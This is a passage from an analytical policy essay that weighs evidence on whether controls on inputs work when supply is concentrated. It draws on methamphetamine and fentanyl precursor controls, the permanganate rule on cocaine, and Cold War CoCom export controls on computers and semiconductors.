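The evidence for 1995 is much better. Methamphetamine cases fell while those for other drugs rose slightly, so a general decline in drug use cannot explain the change. Fewer people entered treatment. Santa Cruz County (1998) reports that 42 per cent of male arrestees in San Diego tested positive for methamphetamine in the first half of 1995 and about 35 per cent in the second half. Reuter and Caulkins give 29 per cent for 1996.

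*The War on Drugs*, a later study by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009), found an even larger disruption after the government interrupted the supply of ingredients in mid-1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions dropped by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent and use among arrestees by 55 per cent. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

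A tripled price is hard to reconcile with the finding of no price rise. Dobkin and Nicosia used data from California, as The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* notes, while Reuter and Caulkins used a federal price series for the whole country. National averages could have diluted a spike that lasted a few months and was worst in one state, but it is still odd that they show no sign of such a large rise. The shortage itself looks real because many other indicators moved in the same direction, but its peak price is uncertain.

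Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, although felony arrests for methamphetamine halved. Suo had written that crime and addiction fell together, but these findings give little support to the claim that restricting ingredients reduced burglary and assault.

Reuter and Caulkins also criticized the studies for concentrating on a control's peak effect, when its benefit depends on the total effect over time. This criticism applies even if every estimate is right. If hospital admissions fall by half and then recover in a straight line over 18 months, the control prevents the equivalent of four and a half months of normal admissions. If they recover in six months, it prevents only one and a half months' worth. The burden on pharmacies, manufacturers and people with colds may last as long as the rule does, so a control's benefits can outweigh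 its burden at first but not over ten years.

### Three explanations for the shortage of 1995

At least three overlapping government actions could have caused the shortage. Suo and Haislip emphasise the action involving overseas suppliers, while Cunningham and Liu tested the new American regulation. The DEA was also raiding American companies that sold tablets to traffickers, and those raids fit the timing of the mid-1995 interruption that Dobkin and Nicosia studied.

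How much concentration mattered, and what kind, depends on which of these caused the shortage. If it was the foreign diplomacy, the shortage supports the usual argument about few factories under few governments. If it was the raids, they worked because a few dishonest companies handled much of the traffickers' supply, even though there were thousands of lawful distributors. If it was the regulation, concentration may have mattered little, because the regulation applied to every seller of ephedrine tablets.

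The raids could have had a large effect only if the companies held a large share of the supply. The best figure, from company records that the DEA seized, is that one tablet maker bought about 191 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in the 17 months to the end of May 1995. Most of it went to traffickers. The company was probably Clifton Pharmaceutical of Pennsylvania. Agents emptied Clifton's warehouse that spring, filling five tractor-trailers.

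That is about 11 tonnes a month, of which between half and all reached traffickers. Suo's overseas network delivered at least 7 tonnes a month, so the tablet maker supplied roughly 45 to 60 per cent of the two flows combined. The share would be lower if the overseas shipments came faster or if other suppliers were active, as some certainly were. The DEA seized more than 25 tonnes from three such companies between May and December 1995. Even so, one company seems to have held a much larger share of the illegal supply than the number of licensed distributors would suggest.

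The timing suggests that the raids triggered the interruption. Diplomacy had been under way since 1994 and the tablet law took effect gradually, whereas the interruption came abruptly in mid-1995. But the raids would probably have done much less on their own, because the overseas source could have expanded to fill the gap. That source was also shrinking by then, so traffickers who lost their tablets could not easily go back to imported powder. The new law then made it harder for another tablet company to take over the ephedrine business. On this reading, all three actions contributed, and none of them alone is a clean test of whether input controls depend on concentrated supply.

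The traffickers' recovery also fits this explanation. Clifton had switched to buying large volumes of pseudoephedrine after the law began to cover ephedrine tablets, so the replacement was in use before the raid. Any company willing to sell pseudoephedrine in bulk could take over Clifton's customers.

### Why few factories were not enough

Suo's count of nine factories dates from 2004, and the number may have been different earlier. In the mid-1980s the main producers were in Germany and Czechoslovakia, and American demand for cold medicine had outgrown their capacity. By 2004 India and China also had factories. New producers could evidently enter the market when lawful demand was strong enough. Still, the industry was small in both periods, and nothing suggests that traffickers had to build factories to get around a control.

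Traffickers found new ways to buy from the existing factories. After the 1997 rule, the supply moved to Canada, where annual imports of pseudoephedrine rose from about 30 tons to more than 100, with no matching increase in population or colds. A few companies in Quebec and Ontario made the powder into pills and sold them to smugglers, Suo told Frontline. Canada began licensing sellers in 2003. Mexico's imports meanwhile rose from 66 to 224 tons in five years, about double what its cold and allergy sufferers needed, according to *Meth crisis moves to Mexico*, a summary of Suo's later reporting by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that limits on shop sales cut the number of American methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but those limits did not affect bulk purchases abroad.

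The small number of factories helped investigators. Once the DEA had identified the manufacturers from the Dallas documents, it knew which governments to approach and got results within months. But a factory in India or the Czech Republic could sell lawfully to a broker, a Canadian pill company or an American wholesaler without knowing where the chemical would end up. Officials had to keep finding out which customers were supplying traffickers, and they often learned of a new route only years after it opened.

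The size of the lawful market made that search much harder than it had been for methaqualone. American imports of pseudoephedrine rose by 160 tonnes, or 41 per cent, in the three years before the 1997 rule took effect, which implies a total of around 550 tonnes by the end of that period. Traffickers could hide large purchases in a trade of that size, and no government was going to shut it down. Haislip needed suppliers to refuse some buyers and keep serving others, but the makers of cold medicine resisted each attempt to define which buyers to refuse.

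The DEA's effort was also inconsistent. It spent about $20 million a year tracking the two chemicals, compared with $700 million on eradicating coca plants in South America, Correctional News reported. Suo found that the agency did not realise how well it had done in 1995. After 1997 it could revoke distributors' licences, but it sent some of them 20, 30 or even 40 warning letters without closing them. Weak enforcement may therefore explain some of the relapse, and a better-funded DEA might have kept the drug scarce for longer. That possibility still counts against the simple version of the argument, in which having few producers is enough for controls to succeed.

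In 2007 Mexico closed Unimed Pharm Chem, a pharmaceutical importer it accused of supplying traffickers. Between January and December the American price of a pure gram of methamphetamine rose by 84 per cent, from about $152 to $280, according to the Department of Justice. Demand was falling, with positive workplace drug tests down by more than half over two years. That should have made the drug cheaper, so the price rise points to a shortage. The shortage cannot be attributed to the closure alone, because Mexico was also tightening its controls on the chemicals used to make the drug.

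Some Mexican producers responded by switching to a method that didn't require ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, although it made a lower-quality drug. The Department of Justice took the switch as a strong sign that producers were struggling to get the two chemicals. In one week of December 2007, Mexican police seized two laboratories in Jalisco that used the new method. The DEA estimated that the larger one could produce 5,500 pounds of methamphetamine a month without buying anything from the nine factories.

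## Cold tablets and fentanyl ingredients: drug inputs with many sources

Methamphetamine did not stay scarce for long, even though controls had to cover only nine factories. If controls depend on concentrated supply, they should do even worse where an input has thousands of sellers, and controls on pharmacy sales of cold tablets did. Fentanyl is harder to reconcile with the concentration argument. American deaths from it have fallen steeply since 2023, possibly because China acted against a chemical trade that many experts had thought too scattered to police.

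In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 of the controls effective. These were 5 of the 10 wholesale controls, 7 of the 25 retail controls, and both closures of companies that had supplied traffickers.

This ranking seems to support the concentration condition, since a country has far fewer wholesalers than shops. But ten wholesale controls and two closures are a small sample. The tablet law and the company closure of 1995 count as separate successes, but they came at about the same time and may have caused a single shortage. Twelve of the 26 studies come from one team, led by James Cunningham. The reviewers saw a high risk in seven studies that some unrelated change had affected the results.

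### Cold tablets

Retail controls succeeded mostly in reducing the number of small laboratories that police found. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted shop sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. The laws limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the packets out of reach. Most states also required identification, and 24 made retailers keep a log of buyers.

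Because the laws began at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had one with states that did not. The number of laboratories fell by 36 per cent, but the fall was largest among the smallest laboratories, so they estimated that domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent. They found no increase in the price of methamphetamine, adjusted for quality, and no change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients.

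Results from single states look similar. Laboratory seizures fell by 47 per cent in Oregon and 63 per cent in Mississippi after shop restrictions in 2005. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription, which cut seizures by at least another half but did not change the price of the drug. In Oklahoma the share of positive urine tests rose. Queensland is a partial exception, because treatment admissions there declined for about two and a half years after a 2006 rule. Closing small laboratories did not make the drug scarce, but it is still worthwhile because they are dangerous and leave toxic waste behind.

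Imports from Mexico explain most of the difference. Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose results Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimated that the restrictions raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. The imported share of the market then rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent near the south-western border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest from it. These extra imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

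That is about what the dominant-supplier formula predicts. In its illustrative example, outsiders who hold half the market and can expand readily offset 75 per cent of the effect of a cut. Mexican producers, who did not buy their ingredients at American pharmacies, held roughly half the market before the laws began.

The two studies disagree about what happened to prices. Dobkin and colleagues found no increase, whereas Freylejer and Orr found increases of 30 to 35 per cent near the border and 40 to 55 per cent far from it. Giommoni and colleagues call the increases minimal, which understates them. If Freylejer and Orr are right, the restrictions made the drug more expensive, though by far less than they would have in a closed market.

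The restrictions disappointed because most of the drug was coming, or could soon come, from producers who never used a shop. The large number of shops was not the reason, since enough of them complied to put many small laboratories out of business. Similarly, when the Czech Republic tightened its rules on the ingredients in 2009, arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall, apparently because organised groups bought the same chemicals in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

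Giommoni and colleagues trace the failed controls to three mistakes. Governments restricted chemicals that traffickers were not using, went after small producers, or left other suppliers and routes open. Only the last mistake depends much on how concentrated supply is. Restricting the wrong chemical, for example, will fail even if a single factory makes it.

### The permanganate result

One of the most lasting successes in the review is a control on a chemical used to make cocaine. The United States had restricted potassium permanganate since 1989. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, rose sharply. DEA's *Control of Sodium Permanganate as a List II Chemical* (2006) added sodium permanganate to the controlled list because cocaine producers could use it instead.

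Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine in the United States then doubled, its purity fell by 35 per cent, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. These changes had reversed little or not at all when the data ended five to eight years later. Methamphetamine controls, by contrast, had usually lost most of their effect within two years.

Jonathan Caulkins remarked that the study by Cunningham's team was either the most important drug policy paper of the century or wrong. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) gives reason to suspect that it was wrong, or at least that it overstates the rule's effect. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the study reports that prices and purity responded almost as soon as the rule took effect. Cunningham's team replies that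 producers held no stockpiles of the chemical. That would explain a quick effect on laboratories in Colombia, but not on cocaine that had already left them.

Colombia also changed its strategy. Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006, five months before the rule took effect, and moved resources from destroying coca plants to seizing cocaine and closing laboratories. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent and laboratory closures by 26 per cent. Either the rule or Colombia's new strategy could have caused a shortage in the United States, and their effects are hard to separate with American data alone.

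European data could help with one of these doubts. South America supplies cocaine to the whole world, so a shortage of an essential chemical there should have reduced the supply of cocaine in Europe too. Giommoni and colleagues propose this test. It would not separate the effect of the American rule from that of the Colombian campaign, which should also have affected every market, but a cocaine shortage confined to the United States would count against both explanations.

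Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about the role of concentration, because Giommoni and colleagues do not report how many firms made sodium permanganate. They attribute the effect's durability to cocaine and heroin producers having fewer alternative chemicals than methamphetamine producers and being less able to move their operations. This explanation concerns substitutability, and it fits the history of the rule, which closed off a replacement that producers had already started using.

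### Chemicals that are not on the list

Methamphetamine producers have had more ways around input controls. When governments restrict an ingredient, some producers make it themselves from unrestricted chemicals. Others buy a substance designed to fall outside the rules, which often has no lawful use.

The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors how countries apply the United Nations drug treaties, received reports of 147 chemicals connected with illegal drug production in one reporting period. Fewer than 15 per cent were under international control. A supplier could sell the other chemicals, at least 125 of them, without breaking an international rule, although some countries have their own restrictions.

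Counting producers is nearly meaningless here because officials cannot list the makers of a substitute that does not exist yet. Haislip wanted to control chemicals with few legitimate uses, and a purpose-made chemical fully meets that test, since banning it costs honest businesses nothing. But the ban comes after the chemical has reached the market, when a chemist may already be working on the next one.

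Governments also have to keep the old controls in place. The United Nations reported in 2026 that methamphetamine producers had partly returned to ephedrine, years after many of them had switched to other chemicals. Producers can evidently switch back and forth, depending on which ingredient is easiest to get.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl should be the worst candidate for an input control because thousands of firms could supply its ingredients. The drug first reached American users directly from China. After Beijing restricted fentanyl-related substances during the first Trump administration, Mexican criminal groups began making fentanyl themselves with ingredients from Chinese companies. None of the studies that met Giommoni and colleagues' standards covers fentanyl, so the debate relies on much newer work.

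Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Science* that a disruption to the fentanyl trade in mid-2023 helped cause the fall in overdose deaths, which exceeded a third by the end of 2024. They described the disruption as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions" against fentanyl's ingredients. Axios' headline, *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026), omits that uncertainty.

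Several indicators suggested that fentanyl had become scarcer. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Seizures fell by 37 per cent over the period in which deaths declined, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026). On Reddit, complaints of shortages rose in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed high in 2024. Caulkins and Reuter, in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, add that counterfeit pills began to contain less fentanyl.

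Canada provides a rough test. Its fentanyl comes mostly from domestic criminals rather than Mexican traffickers, so American action at the Mexican border should make no difference there. Canadian policy also puts more weight on public health, with supervised sites for taking drugs. Yet deaths in Canada began to fall at about the same time as in the United States. The two countries' fentanyl trades shared a reliance on Chinese ingredients.

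This parallel makes it hard to credit a purely American policy. It does not show that the ingredients were responsible, though, because both countries also went through the same pandemic and had ageing populations of opioid users who were adapting to a stronger drug.

The street price of fentanyl has not risen, but this doesn't rule out a shortage. Reuter and Caulkins themselves argued in 2003 that a real shortage should make a drug more expensive, and fentanyl may have become more expensive through lower purity. If a gram of powder costs the same and its purity has dropped from 25 to 11 per cent, the price of the fentanyl inside it has more than doubled. This calculation is only as reliable as the purity figures, which are the most disputed part of the evidence.

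### What the critics found

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the analysis region by region. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen while purity was rising, as well as falling when it fell. They compared the DEA's national purity series with deaths in two periods:

| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
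|---|---|---|
| Purity of fentanyl powder (national) | +102% | −55% |
| Deaths per head, Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Deaths per head, Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| Deaths per head, South | −15% | −47% |
| Deaths per head, West | +9% | −44% |

Purity doubled in the first period, but deaths rose only in the West. In the Midwest they fell by almost half before the supposed shortage had properly begun. The critics also showed how easily a correlation between two time series can mislead. The original study reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but Dasgupta and colleagues found stronger correlations between deaths and both inflation (0.63) and consumer sentiment (−0.73), neither of which can pharmacologically cause an overdose.

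They also doubt the purity figures. In 2023 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of 800 grams or more, and wholesale drugs tend to be purer than what users buy. Some of the rise and later fall in purity may therefore reflect which samples the agency chose to test.

This seriously weakens the national correlation, but it also weakens the critics' test. If the purity series is unrepresentative, the lack of a link between it and deaths in 2022 and 2023 does not show that the drug's real strength didn't matter. The critics' periods of 15 and 12 months are also short for this kind of analysis. The table's last column shows deaths falling by nearly the same amount in every region, which looks more like the result of one common cause than of four local ones. That cause could be a shortage or a national change in how people use drugs.

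Some evidence for weaker fentanyl does not depend on the DEA's samples. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports lower levels in the urine of people entering treatment, although using less fentanyl would also lower those levels. The Reddit posts are independent of the DEA too, but they come only from people who chose to write on one forum. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes that weaker powder does not necessarily mean fewer bags for sale. That is a fair point about wording, but a person's risk of overdose depends on how much fentanyl is in the bag.

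The main explanations other than a shortage also have difficulties. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, looked for a change large and sudden enough to halve fentanyl deaths in about two years. Reuter also co-wrote the Science study, so he has a stake in the answer. Naloxone, which reverses an overdose, went on sale without a prescription in 2023, but the share of ambulance cases in which somebody had already given it rose only from about 16 to 20 per cent. Canada had made it available seven years earlier, yet deaths there began to fall at about the same time as American ones. The US loosened its rules on prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, in January 2023. The number of prescribers jumped, but the number of patients hardly changed.

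Midgette and Reuter take more seriously the spread of xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers mix with fentanyl. The share of powder samples containing it doubled in two years to almost 40 per cent. Many users dislike it and respond by taking less or by smoking instead of injecting. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the fall in deaths did, so it would help to explain the regional pattern, which a single national shock cannot.

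Falling demand may have contributed too. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* points to fewer people starting on prescription opioids, with prescriptions dropping from 46.8 per 100 people in 2019 to 37.5 in 2023. A model published in 2022 predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. But a shrinking pool of users would normally reduce deaths slowly, and this decline was fast. Midgette and Reuter mention a forecast that deaths would take until 2032 to fall to 60,000 a year, but deaths had already dropped below that level in 2024.

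Deaths that do not involve fentanyl can help distinguish between a fentanyl shortage and a general recovery from the pandemic as explanations for the fall in overdose deaths. Midgette and Reuter find that these deaths stayed at 21,000 to 22,000 a year, which suggests a cause specific to fentanyl. Dasgupta and colleagues cite falling deaths from stimulants and other drugs as evidence for a broader cause. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because many people who die after taking stimulants also have fentanyl in their blood. With those cases excluded, the evidence favours a cause within the fentanyl market, though not necessarily a shortage of ingredients.

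### Did China cause it?

The evidence for a shortage of fentanyl ingredients is stronger than the evidence that China caused it. The DEA reported that many producers in Mexico were struggling to obtain key ingredients, and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling abroad. But Presidents Biden and Xi did not agree on a crackdown until November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the Science study, thinks China may have begun its crackdown before the announcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts it, because relations were poor at the time and China would have wanted to publicize any help it was giving.

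The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) gives the Chinese embassy's account of what followed. Between October 2023 and August 2025, the authorities closed 286 companies, made more than 500 delete information about chemical sales, and removed about 160,000 advertisements. They also arrested about 300 people after the summit and restricted some 55 more substances. These measures came too late to start the decline, though they could have deepened it in 2024. Liu (2026) was about right to tell Congress that Chinese controls may have contributed to a wider disruption, but that nobody has established that they reduced American deaths.

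### Many sellers under one government

If China did cause the shortage, that would count against measuring concentration by the number of firms, because the trade in fentanyl ingredients is widely scattered among firms. The trade is probably much more concentrated when suppliers are grouped by the government they operate under. More than half of the world's suppliers are in China, and if they make a similar share of the output, China alone adds over 2,500 to the HHI, enough for a highly concentrated market.

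A regulator can have legal authority over thousands of firms without being able to stop them. Closing 286 companies would have left most of the firms in business. The closures could still have worked if they frightened the remaining sellers, as the DEA's reports of wary suppliers suggest, or if a few firms handled most of the sales to traffickers, much as one tablet maker seems to have done in 1995. No one has published a count of those sales, so the question remains unsettled.

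Many experts doubted in advance that Beijing could control so many producers of fentanyl ingredients, so the concentration argument as people used it predicted failure. Deciding now that the supply was concentrated all along would be too convenient. A fair version of the condition would have to specify beforehand which governments can discipline a large industry. China's central government has unusual power over its companies, and the University of Maryland notes in *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* that few countries could enforce such controls at scale.

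It is harder to explain why no outside supply has appeared. Fentanyl producers can still use other chemicals and methods, and methamphetamine traffickers usually found new sources within two years. Yet American overdose deaths from all drugs were still falling in 2025, when about 69,000 were reported. Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue that he was puzzled that traffickers had not found another source, and suggested that later enforcement in the United States, Mexico and Canada might have prolonged the disruption. Perhaps new suppliers face higher barriers to entry than anyone realised. But a fall in demand would also explain such a long decline, in which case the ingredients matter less than the Science study proposed.

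Relying on one government also makes a control easy to reverse. Chinese cooperation on fentanyl has often collapsed when relations with the United States worsened, and local enforcement still varies. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company no longer sold much of the controlled material to customers abroad, including in Mexico, because its business had changed. The employee added that selling it was still "not much trouble".

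## Western controls on computers and semiconductors for the Soviet bloc

Thousands of firms sell fentanyl ingredients, and more than half of them answer to one government. By contrast, only a few firms made advanced computers during the Cold War, but over time they answered to a growing number of governments. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to try to keep chipmaking equipment and their best computers out of the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union was years behind in computing in the 1970s and 1980s, but the lag alone is weak evidence that controls on a concentrated input worked, because the Soviet economy was also bad at making computers for reasons of its own.

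### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, followed by Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953 and Spain in the 1980s. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish its members. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. At first, American aid kept them cooperating. US aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion in 1949, while Western Europe's total trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

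The members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which included computers. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in late 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958. Members could sell some less sensitive goods in limited quantities, and others if they monitored how the buyer used them.

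A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek a one-off exception, which every member had to approve. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States argued for the strictest embargo, yet it made about half the requests, probably because American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computer products.

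Members also had to agree unanimously to take anything off the list, so a single objection could keep an outdated item on it. Members who no longer believed in the control might then barely enforce it. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, from a 1987 expert panel of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the American government, accepted unanimity for adding controls but not for removing them.

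After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom members stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union. In the first half of the 1980s they added chipmaking equipment and software to the control list and removed simpler computers, ending a ten-year argument about what to control. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in September 1996 and lets each member decide on its own exports, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*.

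### How the industry spread

The United States still had a large lead in computers in the 1970s, but its lead in the chips and machinery that computers depended on shrank quickly. The National Academies' *The Changing Global Economic and Technological Environment* reports that by 1987 Japan had well over half of the world market for high-density memory chips and rivalled the United States in chipmaking equipment. Almost all of that change had happened in the previous five to ten years.

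Japan's rise did not by itself weaken CoCom as a group, because the members, if they acted together, could refuse a Japanese sale as easily as an American one. But the US government now had to persuade the Japanese government, whereas before it had only had to instruct American companies.

Production outside CoCom was harder to control. By 1987 some newly industrialising countries were making large volumes of memory chips and 16-bit microprocessors similar to those on the CoCom list, often in factories owned by multinational companies. The panel expected South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate more than Brazil or India because they depended more on CoCom countries. Even friendly governments generally agreed only to stop the resale of CoCom goods and would not restrict what their own industries made.

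American policy probably sped up this dispersal. The United States claimed authority over the resale of its products by companies in allied countries, and in the early 1980s it tried to stop equipment from reaching a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe. In every European country it visited, the panel heard that some companies were switching to non-American suppliers for controlled items. Where no other supplier existed, many were trying to develop one. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) cites an estimate that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985.

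### Copying IBM, DEC and Intel

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of mainframes on IBM's System/360. It copied the architecture, meaning the instructions and conventions that programs rely on, so that Soviet machines could run IBM's software. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes this as a low-risk choice that avoided much of the cost of developing computers and most of the cost of writing programs. The Soviet Union shared the work with its East European allies, and they called the family Ryad. Its second generation copied IBM's System/370.

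The first two generations of Ryad computers reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. One model planned for the first generation was delayed until the second, partly because its fast circuits overheated. The bloc had less trouble with software, and by the mid-1980s it seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

Soviet engineers did much the same with smaller machines. Their SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers could run unmodified programs written for computers made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Two other models followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's software, so they lacked a main advantage of copying.

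Soviet engineers took between three and seven years to copy Western microprocessors. Their version of Intel's 8080A appeared five years after the original, and their version of the 8086 six years after. They had to adapt the designs to what Soviet factories could make, and often spread a processor over several chips because a single-chip version required more precise manufacturing. They were also capable of original work. An American firm that examined one Soviet microprocessor in 1978 found evidence of a domestic design.

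### Organised acquisition

Copying required a steady supply of Western machines and documents. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave French intelligence the Soviet Union's list of wanted technology and the roubles set aside for each item. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, his papers provided much of the evidence the Reagan administration used to justify tighter controls.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made public many details of how the Soviet Union obtained Western equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production, collected requests from 12 industrial ministries and assigned them to the intelligence services and other agencies. The commission reserved about half a billion roubles a year for documents and single examples of Western equipment, which engineers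 used to improve their own designs. A separate programme bought equipment in bulk for production lines, and from the early 1970s to the early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. CoCom controlled only some of these, so not every purchase was a failure of the embargo.

According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the Soviets fully met more than 3,500 acquisition requests between 1976 and 1980, about half of the total. They estimated that around 70 per cent of what they obtained was subject to Western controls. The share was much the same over the next five years, although controls were tighter. This suggests that the tightening may have had little effect, but the figure covers only successful acquisitions, not those the controls prevented. The officials who wrote the Soviet reports may also have exaggerated their success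 to please their superiors.

Spies obtained much of the most valuable material, and export controls could not have stopped them. Lawfully exported goods were another source. In late 1983 Swedish and West German authorities intercepted much of a Soviet-bound shipment of seven DEC VAX computers, which would have been useful for designing chips, but some of the equipment got through.

### Estimates of the gap

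The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) adds a later estimate to those of 1985 and 1987:

| Technology | Date of estimate | Western or American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | mid-1970s | 10–12 years | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Microelectronics | 1985 | 4–6 years | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Memory chips | 1985 | 3–5 years | CIA |
| Microprocessors | 1985 | 4–6 years | CIA |
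| Minicomputers | 1985 | 4–6 years | CIA |
| IBM-type mainframes | 1985 | 7–8 years | CIA |
| High-performance disks | 1985 | about 10 years | CIA |
| Supercomputers | 1985 | at least 9 years | CIA |
| Most technology with civilian and military uses | 1987 | 5–10 years | National Academies |
| Most key technologies | 1990 | at least 5–10 years | National Academies |

The CIA compared the dates on which similar products first reached customers, a method that understates the lag of a country that can build a new machine but not many of them. Allowing for quantity, quality and cost widened the mainframe gap by about four years, to 11 to 12 years, and the gaps in chips and minicomputers by several years.

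The two government estimates for chips in 1985 agree, but their emphases and forecasts differ. The Office of the Secretary of Defense stressed that bought and stolen equipment had halved the Western lead in a decade. The CIA expected the lead to grow again because Western and Japanese progress was far outpacing Soviet progress. Both could be right, since the first claim covers the previous decade and the second covers the years ahead. Defense officials were also leading the campaign for tighter controls, which gave them a reason to stress Soviet gains.

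### Why a copied design was not enough

A memory factory in Yerevan produced little despite having a complete set of imported equipment. The Soviet Union bought the plant, with extensive documentation, from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, a durable type that suited military use. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976, the same year it stopped making plated-wire memory itself. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA traced the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

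Chips posed a harder version of the same problem. A factory's yield is the share of its output that works. Large American producers said they had raised their yields mainly by making very large numbers of chips, which quickly showed them which steps caused defects. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a thousandth and a hundredth of that, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Making so few chips gave Soviet engineers fewer chances to find their mistakes, and the resulting poor yields kept output low.

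Minicomputer output was similarly small. Soviet officials hoped to overcome problems with yield and reliability and make 1,000 SM machines a year by 1982. DEC alone had almost 100,000 minicomputers installed around the world by the end of 1981.

A finished chip reveals its layout but not the process used to make it. The 1987 National Academies panel pointed out that even American companies with full access to the equipment and every detail of the process needed great care and considerable time to set up a second factory in a foreign subsidiary. It therefore thought that, for most products, a few units reaching the Soviet bloc would add little to Soviet military strength.

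Copying also kept the Soviet industry behind the companies it followed. Engineers had to obtain the original, work out its design, adapt it to Soviet parts and start production, and by then the original maker was usually selling a successor. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), a note in the files of the American computer scientist John McCarthy, describes the process as repeated copying of updated versions. On this view, an embargo could do harm late in the process by cutting off the next version of a design to which the Soviets had already committed.

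Soviet engineers also had to choose models they could build. The CIA expected them to copy DEC's VAX 11/750, whose processor had four circuit boards, before the earlier VAX 11/780, which had 23. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), Soviet officials admitted by 1991 that their chip industry could no longer make the components needed to keep copying Western computers.

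### Personal computers, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment

CoCom controlled products whose supply varied greatly in concentration. The 1991 computer panel defined a commodity by eight features and advised governments not to control hardware with at least six of them. The eight features included a million units produced, a price below $25,000, and makers in at least two countries outside CoCom. Personal computers compatible with IBM's PC/AT easily qualified as commodities. Their makers had sold well over a million, and some cost little more than $1,000.

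CoCom removed many such products from its list in June 1990. By then, Soviet buyers could already buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, and these purchases were lawful if the machines contained no controlled American parts. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* noted that personal computers had also made it simple for the Soviets to obtain many advanced microprocessors and memory chips.

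American law had long recognised that foreign supply could undermine controls, but officials were slow to act on it. Congress required the Commerce Department to drop a control once it found foreign availability, unless negotiations ended the outside supply within 18 months. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* reports that the department completed 20 assessments in four years, and only three found foreign availability. The Defense Department had acquired an effective veto. The agencies also had not agreed on what terms such as "sufficient quantity" meant, so each could interpret the evidence to suit its own position.

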